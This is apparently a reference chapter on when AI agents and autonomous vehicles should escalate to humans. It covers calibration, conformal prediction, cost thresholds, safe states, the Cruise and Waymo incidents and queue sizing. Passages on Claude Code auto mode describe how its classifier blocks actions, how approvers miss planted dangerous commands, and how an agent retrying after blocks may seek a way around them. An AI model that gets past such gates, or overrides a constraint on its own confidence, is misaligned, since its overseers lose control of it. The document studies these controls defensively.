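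Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, and statistically correcting the original estimates gave better calibration. Such a correction needs a record of past successes and failures on similar tasks.

Language models do better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105, but five models did worse than random guessing.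 So a model's stated confidence can be good enough to use, at least on questions like these, but an operator can't assume this is true of any given model.

Out-of-distribution cases are harder because there may be no record from which to correct the estimate. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a classifier to reject an input. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't reliably tell which label fits, for example because the labels overlap for similar inputs. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike the training data. A model that has learned only which labels go with which inputs can help detect ambiguity but not novelty. If it was trained on European traffic signs, it may be 99% confident in its label for a Chinese sign because that sign is far from the boundary between two European ones.

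In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how badly confidence thresholds can fail on new tasks, using small language models that choose from a list of options. They calibrated the models on tasks such as sorting news articles, then tested them on others, including sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types. On two of the new tasks, even the most confident 5% of the smallest model's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so raising the threshold would not have made those answers safe.

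Another test removed the correct option, so every answer was wrong. The full procedure, designed to withhold doubtful answers, still gave one about 60% of the time. The models did much better when the options included "none of the above". On a task where that was the right answer half the time, their accuracy was only four or five percentage points below normal.

It is better to treat novelty as a reason to distrust p than to lower p according to a novelty score. Saeed and colleagues found little support for such a correction. A risk estimate based only on distance from past inputs was close to chance at telling wrong answers from right ones. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and some familiar-looking ones were hard. Sending unfamiliar inputs to a stricter threshold also changed little, partly because that threshold was often the same as the ordinary one. Training a separate model to judge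 confidence may not solve the problem either, since *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that the gains from such models did not reliably carry over to other kinds of task.

### Deciding partway through a task

An agent's chance of success can become clearer as it works. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats escalation as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent decides at every step whether to carry on or hand the task to a stronger model. Let B be the agent's current estimate that it will succeed, q the stronger model's chance of success, L the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of handing over, κ the cost of each further step, and T − t the number of steps left. The two expected costs are

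hand over now: γ + (1 − q)L

finish alone: (T − t)κ + (1 − B)L

Handing over is cheaper when

B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

If the stronger model is always right and no steps remain, the threshold is the same as in the basic rule. It falls when the stronger model is less reliable, because there is less to gain from asking, and rises when more steps remain, because there is more to lose by finishing alone.

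This comparison ignores the option of working a little longer and deciding with better evidence. Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. In a simulation with 40 steps, the simple comparison handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step, and got 93.4% right. The best policy waited unless the outlook was very poor, handed over 40%, and got 96.0% right. The simulation was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so it tests the mathematics, not how real models behave.

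Shaikh also ran a small test with two coding models on 257 programming tasks. The smaller model solved 62.3% alone and the larger 80.9%. Handing over to the larger model whenever the estimate fell below 0.5 solved 74.7%. This generated about as much text as using the smaller model alone, because the agent abandoned failing attempts early. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, so handing over often did not help. Shaikh used one fixed threshold and one pair of models, and did not test the best policy from the theory.

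How well this method works depends on the estimate B. Shaikh proves that, with the simple threshold, errors in B add a loss of at most L times their average size. The agent's confident errors are the most damaging. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often.

It is unclear how well agents can judge a task in progress. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to estimate the chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Confidence usually fell for two of them, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Shaikh instead calculated estimates with a formula fitted to a model's word-by-word probabilities in runs with known results, and these estimates became more informative as the work went on. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which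 method is better.

Shaikh's design has two gaps when applied to an escalation tier. First, a stronger model may be better at the task, but it has no more authority over backup retention than the weaker one. Second, the agent in the test could safely discard unfinished text, but a maintenance agent that stops halfway may already have deleted something, so it has to decide whether to escalate before its first irreversible step.

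### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases without assuming that a model's confidence is accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. KnowNo removes the options whose probability is below the threshold. If one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

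To set the cut-off, the designers collect N example situations with known right answers. Each situation's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For an allowed error rate ε, they rank the scores from smallest to largest and set q̂ to the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

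For example, with 19 situations and ε = 0.1, the rank is 18. Suppose the 18th score is 0.7, so that KnowNo keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. A user asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives them 0.5 and 0.4, both options remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

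The right answer is then among the remaining options at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor. A model that was often confidently wrong in the examples gets a larger q̂, so it keeps more options and asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo needed help in 86% of kitchen tasks, compared with 67% for a version of Google's PaLM 2, but it still met its target of 85% correct plans. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. They report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

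The guarantee assumes that the person always helps correctly and that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly. It also requires the examples and the new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. Independent draws from the same unchanging conditions satisfy this. When conditions change, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, new surroundings and changes in operator behavior as causes. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a system can also cause the change, since a new control policy affects which situations it meets later.

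Even when nothing changes, the guarantee holds on average across all cases, not for each kind of case. If 2% of an agent's actions are unforeseen, it could be wrong about all of them and still meet a 95% target.

Later results under changed conditions are mixed. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small planning model so that fewer options passed the cut-off, which reduced requests for help from 12.7% to 9.7% of steps compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They then tested it with unfamiliar objects in a different-sized grid, using the same cut-off. It produced correct plans, with help when it asked, in 98.1% of 80 test missions, above the 95% target. The mission types were unchanged, however, and no theorem guaranteed the result.

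Saeed and colleagues tried a wider range of changes and got worse results. With a target of at most 10% errors, conformal prediction exceeded the target in 14 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 9 of 27 for the larger. The researchers' alternative tries thresholds on labelled examples, from strict to lenient, and stops before the error rate, with an allowance for chance, could exceed the target. Combined with a learned risk score, it exceeded the target in 5 tests for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, but it also answered fewer questions. Conformal prediction was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it controls whether the right answer is among the options kept, not how often a single remaining option is wrong. The researchers say no guarantee is possible for changes that the calibration data do not represent.

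Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a robot planner that tests whether new data match the old. If they don't, it switches to a method that becomes more cautious after each miss and less cautious otherwise. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) adjust a language model's threshold using only partial feedback, such as a thumbs up or down. Both methods control errors over a long run. They suit frequent, minor mistakes, because the system has to make some mistakes before it can learn from them.

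### Acting, asking or escalating

The basic rule has two options, but a gate with an escalation tier has a third, since it can also ask an ordinary approver. The following comparison is this reference's own illustration and not a published result. Let L be the cost of a wrong action, a the cost of asking the approver, m the share of bad actions that the approver lets through, e the cost of a full escalation, and v the value of fixing the rule for future cases. The expected costs are

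act: (1 − p)L

ask: a + m(1 − p)L

escalate: e − v

The last line assumes that the full review always catches a wrong action. All three leave out good actions that a reviewer refuses by mistake.

This example uses p = 0.9, L = 100, a = 1, e = 5 and v = 0. It sets m to 0.864, the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. The expected loss is then 10 for acting, 1 + 0.864 × 10 = 9.64 for asking and 5 for escalating. Consulting the approver adds a fifth as much loss as consulting the rule owner, but it removes so little of the risk that asking is hardly better than acting.

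The table repeats the calculation for other values of p, and for a more attentive approver who misses 34% of bad actions, about the share that players missed in the browser game about permission prompts:

| p | Act | Ask, m = 0.864 | Ask, m = 0.34 | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 18.28 | 7.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9.64 | 4.40 | 5 |
| 0.94 | 6 | 6.18 | 3.04 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.86 | 1.34 | 5 |

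With the inattentive approver, asking is never the best option at these costs, so the agent should escalate when p is below 0.95 and act when it is above. With the attentive approver, asking is best when p is between about 0.88 and 0.98. The need for a separate tier therefore depends heavily on how well ordinary approval works, and a company that can make its approvers more attentive may need to escalate much less.

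The threshold also depends on how reliable the review is. If the rule owner also misses a share of bad actions, the expected loss from escalating at p = 0.9 is 5 plus 10 times that share. Once the share passes 46%, escalating is no longer better than relying on the inattentive approver. Approval fatigue could raise the share that high.

So far v has been zero. It should include only what the company would not gain without escalating. Suppose the missing rule would otherwise cause three more escalations at a cost of 5 each, and writing it costs 3. If the rule would be written only after an escalation, then v = 12 and escalating has a net cost of −7, so the agent should escalate even an action that is certainly right. But if the gate lets a harmless action run and logs that no rule covered it, somebody can write the rule next week. The company can then get most of that value without delaying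 the action, and v should exclude that part.

### Actions that should always escalate

A designer should require escalation for some actions whatever p is, including actions whose harm nobody can reverse. If losing the only copy of a customer's records is 10,000 times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 99.99%, and showing that an agent meets it would take about 30,000 test cases without an error. The figure of 10,000 is also a guess. When neither p nor this ratio is reliable, a fixed requirement to escalate is simpler than a formula that would nearly always give the same answer, and it doesn't suggest precision that the estimates lack.

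Actions that would break a constraint are the other group, for a different reason. The probability p measures how likely the action is to turn out right, not whether the agent has the authority to take it. The disk-space agent may be 99.9% sure that nobody needs the old backups, and it may be correct, but the rule's owner still decides how long to keep them. If enough confidence could outweigh the limit, the limit would be only another factor to weigh. The agent would also tend to break the limit when it was most overconfident, since an agent that compares many plans is likely to favour those whose chances it overestimates.

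A gate can enforce this without estimating p by escalating every action that has a listed effect, such as reducing the number of backups. Some of these escalations will waste effort. At p = 0.999 and L = 100, acting has an expected loss of 0.1, while escalating has a loss of 5. A long list would waste too much effort, so it makes sense to include only effects that are irreversible or that a constraint forbids.

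Mandatory escalation, like denial, suits only systems that can safely wait. If stopping in a live traffic lane is more dangerous than a wrong turn, then c_l exceeds c_w, the threshold 1 − c_l/c_w is negative, and a system following the basic rule never escalates.

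## What the system does while a case is pending

While an action in the escalation tier awaits a decision, the simplest thing the system can do is refuse that action and leave everything else alone. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of denying access by default. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that the principle depends on a hidden assumption about what people use computers for.

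The 1975 paper dealt almost entirely with access to stored information. If a system denies Alice access to another file, she can still read whatever she could read before, so the denial makes nothing worse. But many systems now control physical objects. If such a system denies a person's request to take control, the object keeps doing what it was doing, which may be why the person asked.

Massacci gives the example of a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. Attackers flooded its internet connection with traffic, so the heaters could not reach their home server. The heaters kept rebooting to restore the connection, but could not restore it while the attack continued. These reboots, rather than the traffic itself, shut down the heating. After a freezing week, the solution was to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall. Massacci adds that things could have been worse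 if the software had also refused manual access.

The other example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed on Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights. Massacci, citing the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, writes that the Ethiopian Airlines pilots tried to take control back from the anti-stall software at 05:43:11 on 10 March 2019. Nine seconds later the software, still acting on faulty sensor data, put the aircraft into a dive. Massacci describes this as a refused request for administrator privileges. This is an analogy, since the pilots were working the flight controls and not asking a gate for permission, but it shows how software can be operating normally by its own measures while the people on board have lost control.

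Granting control by default would not solve the problem. Massacci imagines a pilot on the ground who could use a satellite link to take over any aircraft in trouble, and points out that a terrorist might use the same link to crash one. Designers therefore have to work out a safe state for each system, and the ones they have found for robots, cars and spacecraft are quite different.

### The Simplex architecture

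A system with a Simplex architecture has two controllers and a monitor that switches between them. The complex controller, which may be a learned model, does the normal work. The simple controller does less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe if it takes over within a known range of conditions. The monitor checks each command before it runs, and if the command would take the system outside that range, the simple controller takes over.

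The switch has to happen early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Suppose a warehouse robot is moving at speed v. It can accelerate at a and brake at b, and its monitor checks every Δ seconds. In the worst case, the robot accelerates until the next check and only then starts to brake. The monitor should therefore hand over unless the clear distance ahead is at least

vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2b)

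At 2 metres per second, with a and b both 1 metre per second squared and a check every half second, this comes to 1 + 0.125 + 3.125 = 4.25 metres. The robot can stop from its present speed in 2 metres, so a monitor that did not allow for the delay between checks would switch more than 2 metres too late.

The same idea would suit the heaters in Lappeenranta. Their simple controller could be an ordinary thermostat that holds a fixed temperature whenever the server is unreachable.

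The verification covers only the dangers that the engineers modelled. It shows that the robot will stop before an obstacle its sensors have detected, but not that the sensors will detect a glass door. A fallback can also be so cautious that the system stops being useful, as happened in the *AutoAgent0* driving tests until the researchers added recovery manoeuvres.

### The minimal risk condition

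The usual safe state for a driverless vehicle is a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that despite the name, the remaining risk need not be minimal.

Under the industry's classification, a level 4 vehicle must reach safety without human help. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this definition should include a minimum standard for cars waiting for remote assistance. A car would qualify as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

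In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their vehicles use remote staff. According to Waymo's reply, a request for help proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and asks for more context, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. It stays in control while it waits. In the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anybody answers.
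3. If a remote assistant suggests something, the car checks the suggestion against its current surroundings and can reject or delay it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking the suggested route.
4. If the car loses its connection, it looks for a suitable place to pull over.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a similar rule. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), if nobody answers a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway.

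The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, points out that these plans assume the vehicle can reach a safe place without the guidance it asked for. This is a serious weakness, because a car that doesn't know how to get past an obstruction may not know how to get out of the way either. Waymo has built a tool for one such case, when a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

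### Spacecraft safe mode

Spacecraft often have to wait much longer for help. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, and engineers may need days to find a fault. When the onboard software detects a problem it cannot handle, it puts the craft into safe mode. The craft typically stops its planned activities and turns off instruments it does not need. It points its solar panels at the Sun, keeps its equipment warm enough, turns an antenna towards Earth and waits for commands.

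The software can protect the craft this way without understanding what went wrong. Engineers on the ground diagnose the fault and decide when normal work can resume, and they can change the software or the commands before it does. This is probably the existing design closest to an escalation tier.

Safe mode works because a spacecraft in open space can usually drift for a long time without harm. But if the craft entered safe mode while firing its engine to enter orbit, the interrupted burn could send it past the planet. For manoeuvres like this, engineers generally set the craft to work around faults and keep going. Similarly, a server can safely stop between tasks, but stopping halfway through a database change may leave the data unusable.

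### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, and Koopman combined their findings into a timeline:

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
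| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| within 5 | Remote assistants connect and see it already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

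If the abnormal wheel movement had not cut the manoeuvre short, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

The pullover was a safety measure. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either moved the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who or what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified the collision with the pedestrian as a side impact, so the car pulled over. Cruise also reports Exponent's finding that an error in the car's map contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not detect this.

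Exponent found no hardware or software faults, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would have raised no alarm. But there was other evidence that something was wrong: the car had lost track of a pedestrian, it had detected a collision, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote assistants before it moved again. They connected within five seconds, so the wait would have been short.

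Waiting has a cost too. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars out of the way quickly because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. Let h be the probability that somebody is under the car, D the harm of moving in that case, and B the harm of blocking the lane until a person has looked. Moving at once is better only when

hD < B, or equivalently h < B/D

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move only when the chance that moving would drag someone is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit something it cannot identify will rarely have enough evidence to put the chance that low. On a motorway at night, staying stopped would be much more dangerous because another vehicle might crash into the car, so moving could be justified even at a higher chance of dragging someone.

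Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that a car with the update would have stayed where it was in the October collision. The update fixes this particular misreading, but a rule to wait briefly after any collision would also cover misreadings that nobody has seen yet. Not all companies have adopted such a rule. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an operator has confirmed the collision. Pulling over is safe only if the car can rule out a person underneath.

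The car in the collision misread the scene, so the manoeuvre it chose as safe was dangerous. Any system that escalates because it may have misunderstood a situation can make the same mistake, so its safe state should do little harm under each plausible interpretation, including those the system considers unlikely.

### Holding a software agent

A software agent can usually wait without endangering anyone. It can pause, undo what it has done, or carry on with work that the pending decision does not affect.

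Pausing is the simplest option, but the problem can keep growing while the agent waits. If the disk-space agent's server has 40 gigabytes free and fills at 2 gigabytes an hour, the agent can wait 20 hours before the disk is full. It should send this figure with the request so that the rule owner knows how long they have to decide. The agent also has to pause at a sensible point. If it has stopped the backup service to edit the settings, pausing there would leave the company without new backups, so it should first restart the service with the old settings.

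Undoing works well for changes to files under version control, which keeps earlier versions. Anthropic gives this as one reason Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without sending each edit to the classifier. Undoing works badly once an action's effects have spread. If the agent has shortened the retention period, changing it back doesn't restore the copies that the backup service has deleted since. A backup service could make such mistakes reversible by moving expired copies to a holding area for a week before deleting them. An attempt to undo something is also an action, so the gate should check it like any other.

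Anthropic designed auto mode to let the agent carry on after a block, so that a false alarm leads to one retry instead of ending the session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses auto mode, included a block. If every block had paused the agent until somebody answered, about one in ten of those sessions would have stopped at least once.

The agent should have less of this freedom when an action has been escalated. While the retention change is pending, the disk-space agent can safely keep deleting temporary files. But the hold should cover every other way of reducing the number of backups, because the rule owner has not yet decided whether to allow fewer of them.

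In auto mode, Claude Code returns to a person after 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in a session. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in Anthropic's test, so if false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. They are not independent, since an agent often retries with something similar, but three consecutive blocks are still good evidence that the agent is stuck or is pushing against a real restriction. The limit of 20 catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would reach it after about 5,000 checked calls on average.

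Both limits depend only on the number of blocked actions, not on how serious each one is. A single attempt to destroy the backups adds one to the count, the same as an attempt to install an unfamiliar package. An escalation tier would need to call the rule owner at the first serious case.

If nobody is there to ask, the agent now keeps working with the action blocked. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the process ended once the agent reached a limit. Ending the process is safer when the agent may be looking for a way around the block, provided that it has left nothing half finished. But somebody still has to find out that the process ended. If a scheduled job ends at two in the morning and no other program reports it, nobody will know to add the missing rule before the next night.

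A request can also go unanswered when people are nominally available. In Microsoft's tutorial, for example, a request fails after five minutes. An expired request should never count as approval, because silence doesn't show whether the action is safe. But if the system drops the request, the case is lost. It makes more sense for the system to pass the request to a deputy when the first person does not answer, and to keep a record even if the action never runs.

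An answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose the agent asks on Friday to delete all but the last seven days of backups, and the rule owner agrees on Monday. If the weekend's backups failed, the older copies matter much more than they did when the agent asked. The gate should therefore recheck the relevant facts before it runs an approved action. Zoox's reply to Markey describes the same precaution for robotaxis. If a remote worker has been viewing outdated images, the vehicle is supposed to disregard any advice that conflicts with its current surroundings.

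### Who receives the case and what they see

Someone has to end the wait before the safe state runs out, and the rule owner has to decide whether the rules should change. For a disk with 20 hours left, one person can often do both. For a car in a traffic lane, the rule owner cannot answer in time, so a trained person on duty has to deal with the car and then pass the case to the rule owner.

Waymo matches each request with an available assistant certified for that type of question. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, speaks to the police and passengers, and arranges towing. A company also needs a way for these teams to reach whoever writes the driving rules.

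The Cruise collision shows how information can get lost as it is passed on. The remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, saw and heard the collision almost as it happened. Twenty minutes later, Cruise's incident team in San Francisco labelled it a minor collision. The rating was not raised to the most serious level for two hours, and more than six hours passed before the response team received a message stating clearly that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise had written a procedure for such incidents, but staff abandoned it because it required too much manual work. Koopman recommends scripting in advance who passes what information to whom, logging these messages, and practising the procedure.

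The reviewer also has to see enough to answer correctly. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin, Texas, in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash.

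The car was already in a safe state, and the escalation took it out of that state. Markey's office sees the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to remote work.

The question covered only a fact and left out that a "No" would send the car past a bus that might be loading children. A better request would state why the system stopped, which rule is at stake, what each answer would cause, and how long the system can wait. For the retention change, the rule owner should see how many backups the service would delete, how old they are, that no rule covers the change, and that the disk has 20 hours left. If a wrong answer could do serious harm, the gate could also require a second person to agree before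 the system leaves its safe state. That would double the work for those cases, so it would suit only a few of them.

### When many cases arrive together

Even good reviewers become a bottleneck when they have little spare time. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one reviewer handles an average of μ an hour, with review times that vary randomly (technically, following an exponential distribution). If λ is less than μ, the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is

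W = 1/(μ − λ)

and the average number of cases waiting or under review is λW. For a reviewer who handles 10 cases an hour:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

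Each review takes six minutes on average, so nearly all of the two-hour delay at 9.5 arrivals per hour is waiting. Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals per hour adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the delay four times as long. A company that staffs for the average load, with little to spare, will therefore have long delays even without an emergency.

A surge in cases causes longer delays. If 30 cases arrive in one hour and the reviewer can finish 10 an hour, 20 are left over. If arrivals then fall to 8 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 2 an hour and takes about 10 hours to clear.

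The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a surge of this kind, as Waymo's cars requested confirmation at dark traffic signals. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager told city supervisors that slow responses left some cars standing at intersections. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages among the just over 800 cars that entered the affected area, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes.

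The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge of requests, so routine confirmations delayed some of the most urgent calls.

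Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Waymo simply had too few remote assistants. In February 2026 it had about 70 on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer 8,400 an hour, more than the roughly 7,000 dark signals the cars crossed that Saturday. But the 30 seconds is a guess, the assistants also served other cities, and a car stuck in gridlock probably takes much longer to help. All seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles request assistance, so outsiders cannot do this calculation properly.

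How the queue was organised may have mattered as much as its capacity. Smith, writing before Waymo had explained the delays, suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral. Some pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A system that treats each car separately may answer the one at the back first, even though it can't move until the one at the front does. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent failure of the cars' software.

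The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but here a single event caused thousands of them. When cases share a cause, the gate should group them and send the rule owner one question, such as whether cars may treat every dark signal in the area as a four-way stop without confirmation. One answer could have resolved most of the queued cases. Waymo's later update, which gives the cars information about regional outages, should also shorten the queue because the cars will request confirmation less often.

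The order for handling the remaining cases should account for how long each safe state can last, how much harm the wait is doing, and how many other cases a decision would unblock. First come, first served is a poor choice when one car is blocking an ambulance and another is waiting in a quiet street. Waymo told the supervisors that it has since created a triage system for operational problems.

A company can also reduce the number of new cases. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when they are under pressure, can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more people or transfer work to another centre. Waymo eventually paused its service in San Francisco, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. An operator of software agents could hold new tasks when the queue reaches a set length. It is better to choose that length in advance, because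 during a surge the people who would decide are busy answering requests.

Cases are also decided sooner when reviewers share a queue. If two reviewers have separate queues, each receiving 8 cases an hour, and a case takes 30 minutes on average from arrival to decision, combining the queues cuts that average to about 17 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. Waymo's general pool of assistants has this advantage, but a rule owner usually does not, because sometimes only one person or committee has authority over a matter such as backup retention. The rule owner then needs a deputy with the same authority and a gate that sends few harmless cases.

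The detector's false-alarm rate largely determines whether that is possible. In the earlier example with Claude Code's figures, 10,000 actions produced about 48 blocks, 40 of them on harmless actions. If a company's agents took that many actions in an hour and every block went to a reviewer, five reviewers each handling 10 cases an hour would be busy 96% of the time. Halving the false alarms would leave about 28 cases an hour, and the reviewers would be busy 56% of the time.

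## Breaking a constraint in an emergency

Sometimes keeping a constraint does more harm than breaking it, and the harm will occur before anyone with authority can respond. The system then has no safe state available, because the constraint blocks the safest action.

During the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the crew needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that hold emergency cooling water under nitrogen pressure, to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core. The plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence, prohibited this while the cooling system was still at substantial pressure. Nobody had foreseen the need during licensing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave this example in a proposed rule attached to Chilk's *Staff Requirements* (1982). The commission's regulations at the time allowed no departure from a licence under any circumstances, and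 it acknowledged that "absolute compliance" could stop a plant from protecting the public.

The NRC also described less dramatic conflicts. When several failures happen at once, two emergency procedures can contradict each other. A routine equipment test can come due during an accident, when it would distract the crew or take a needed pump out of service.

The usual remedy is an override, which is a deliberate and recorded departure from a constraint. Somebody reviews the departure afterwards. The law provides for overrides in both aviation and nuclear power.

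### Emergency authority in aviation and nuclear power

The US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A pilot who does so must send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

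A pilot may leave an assigned altitude without permission to avoid a collision, but can't use that emergency to justify breaking an unrelated rule. A pilot who deviates from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), is stricter. The eCFR text allows a plant to take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and the plant can take it only when no action that complies with the licence and gives adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear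 power reactors* sets the deadline for telling the NRC.

| | 14 CFR 91.3 | 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | an emergency in which the public needs immediate protection and no adequate compliant action is apparent |
| Who decides | the pilot in command | a licensed senior operator, at a minimum |
| How far the departure may go | as far as the emergency requires | reasonable action needed to protect the public |
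| Report | in writing, if the FAA's head requests it | to the NRC as soon as practical, and within one hour |

The words "immediately apparent" mean that a crew must consider the obvious alternatives but need not search for obscure ones. If the crew had to prove that no compliant action existed, the proof could take longer than the emergency allows.

The NRC decided not to require its staff to agree to each departure. A review group that studied Three Mile Island had recommended getting agreement from the most senior plant and NRC personnel available. The NRC objected that this would amount to amending the licence without the proper procedure, would shift the burden of safety from the plant to the regulator, and might leave the decision to on-site NRC staff who were not qualified to make it. As the rule owner, the NRC therefore takes no part in the decision but learns of it within an hour.

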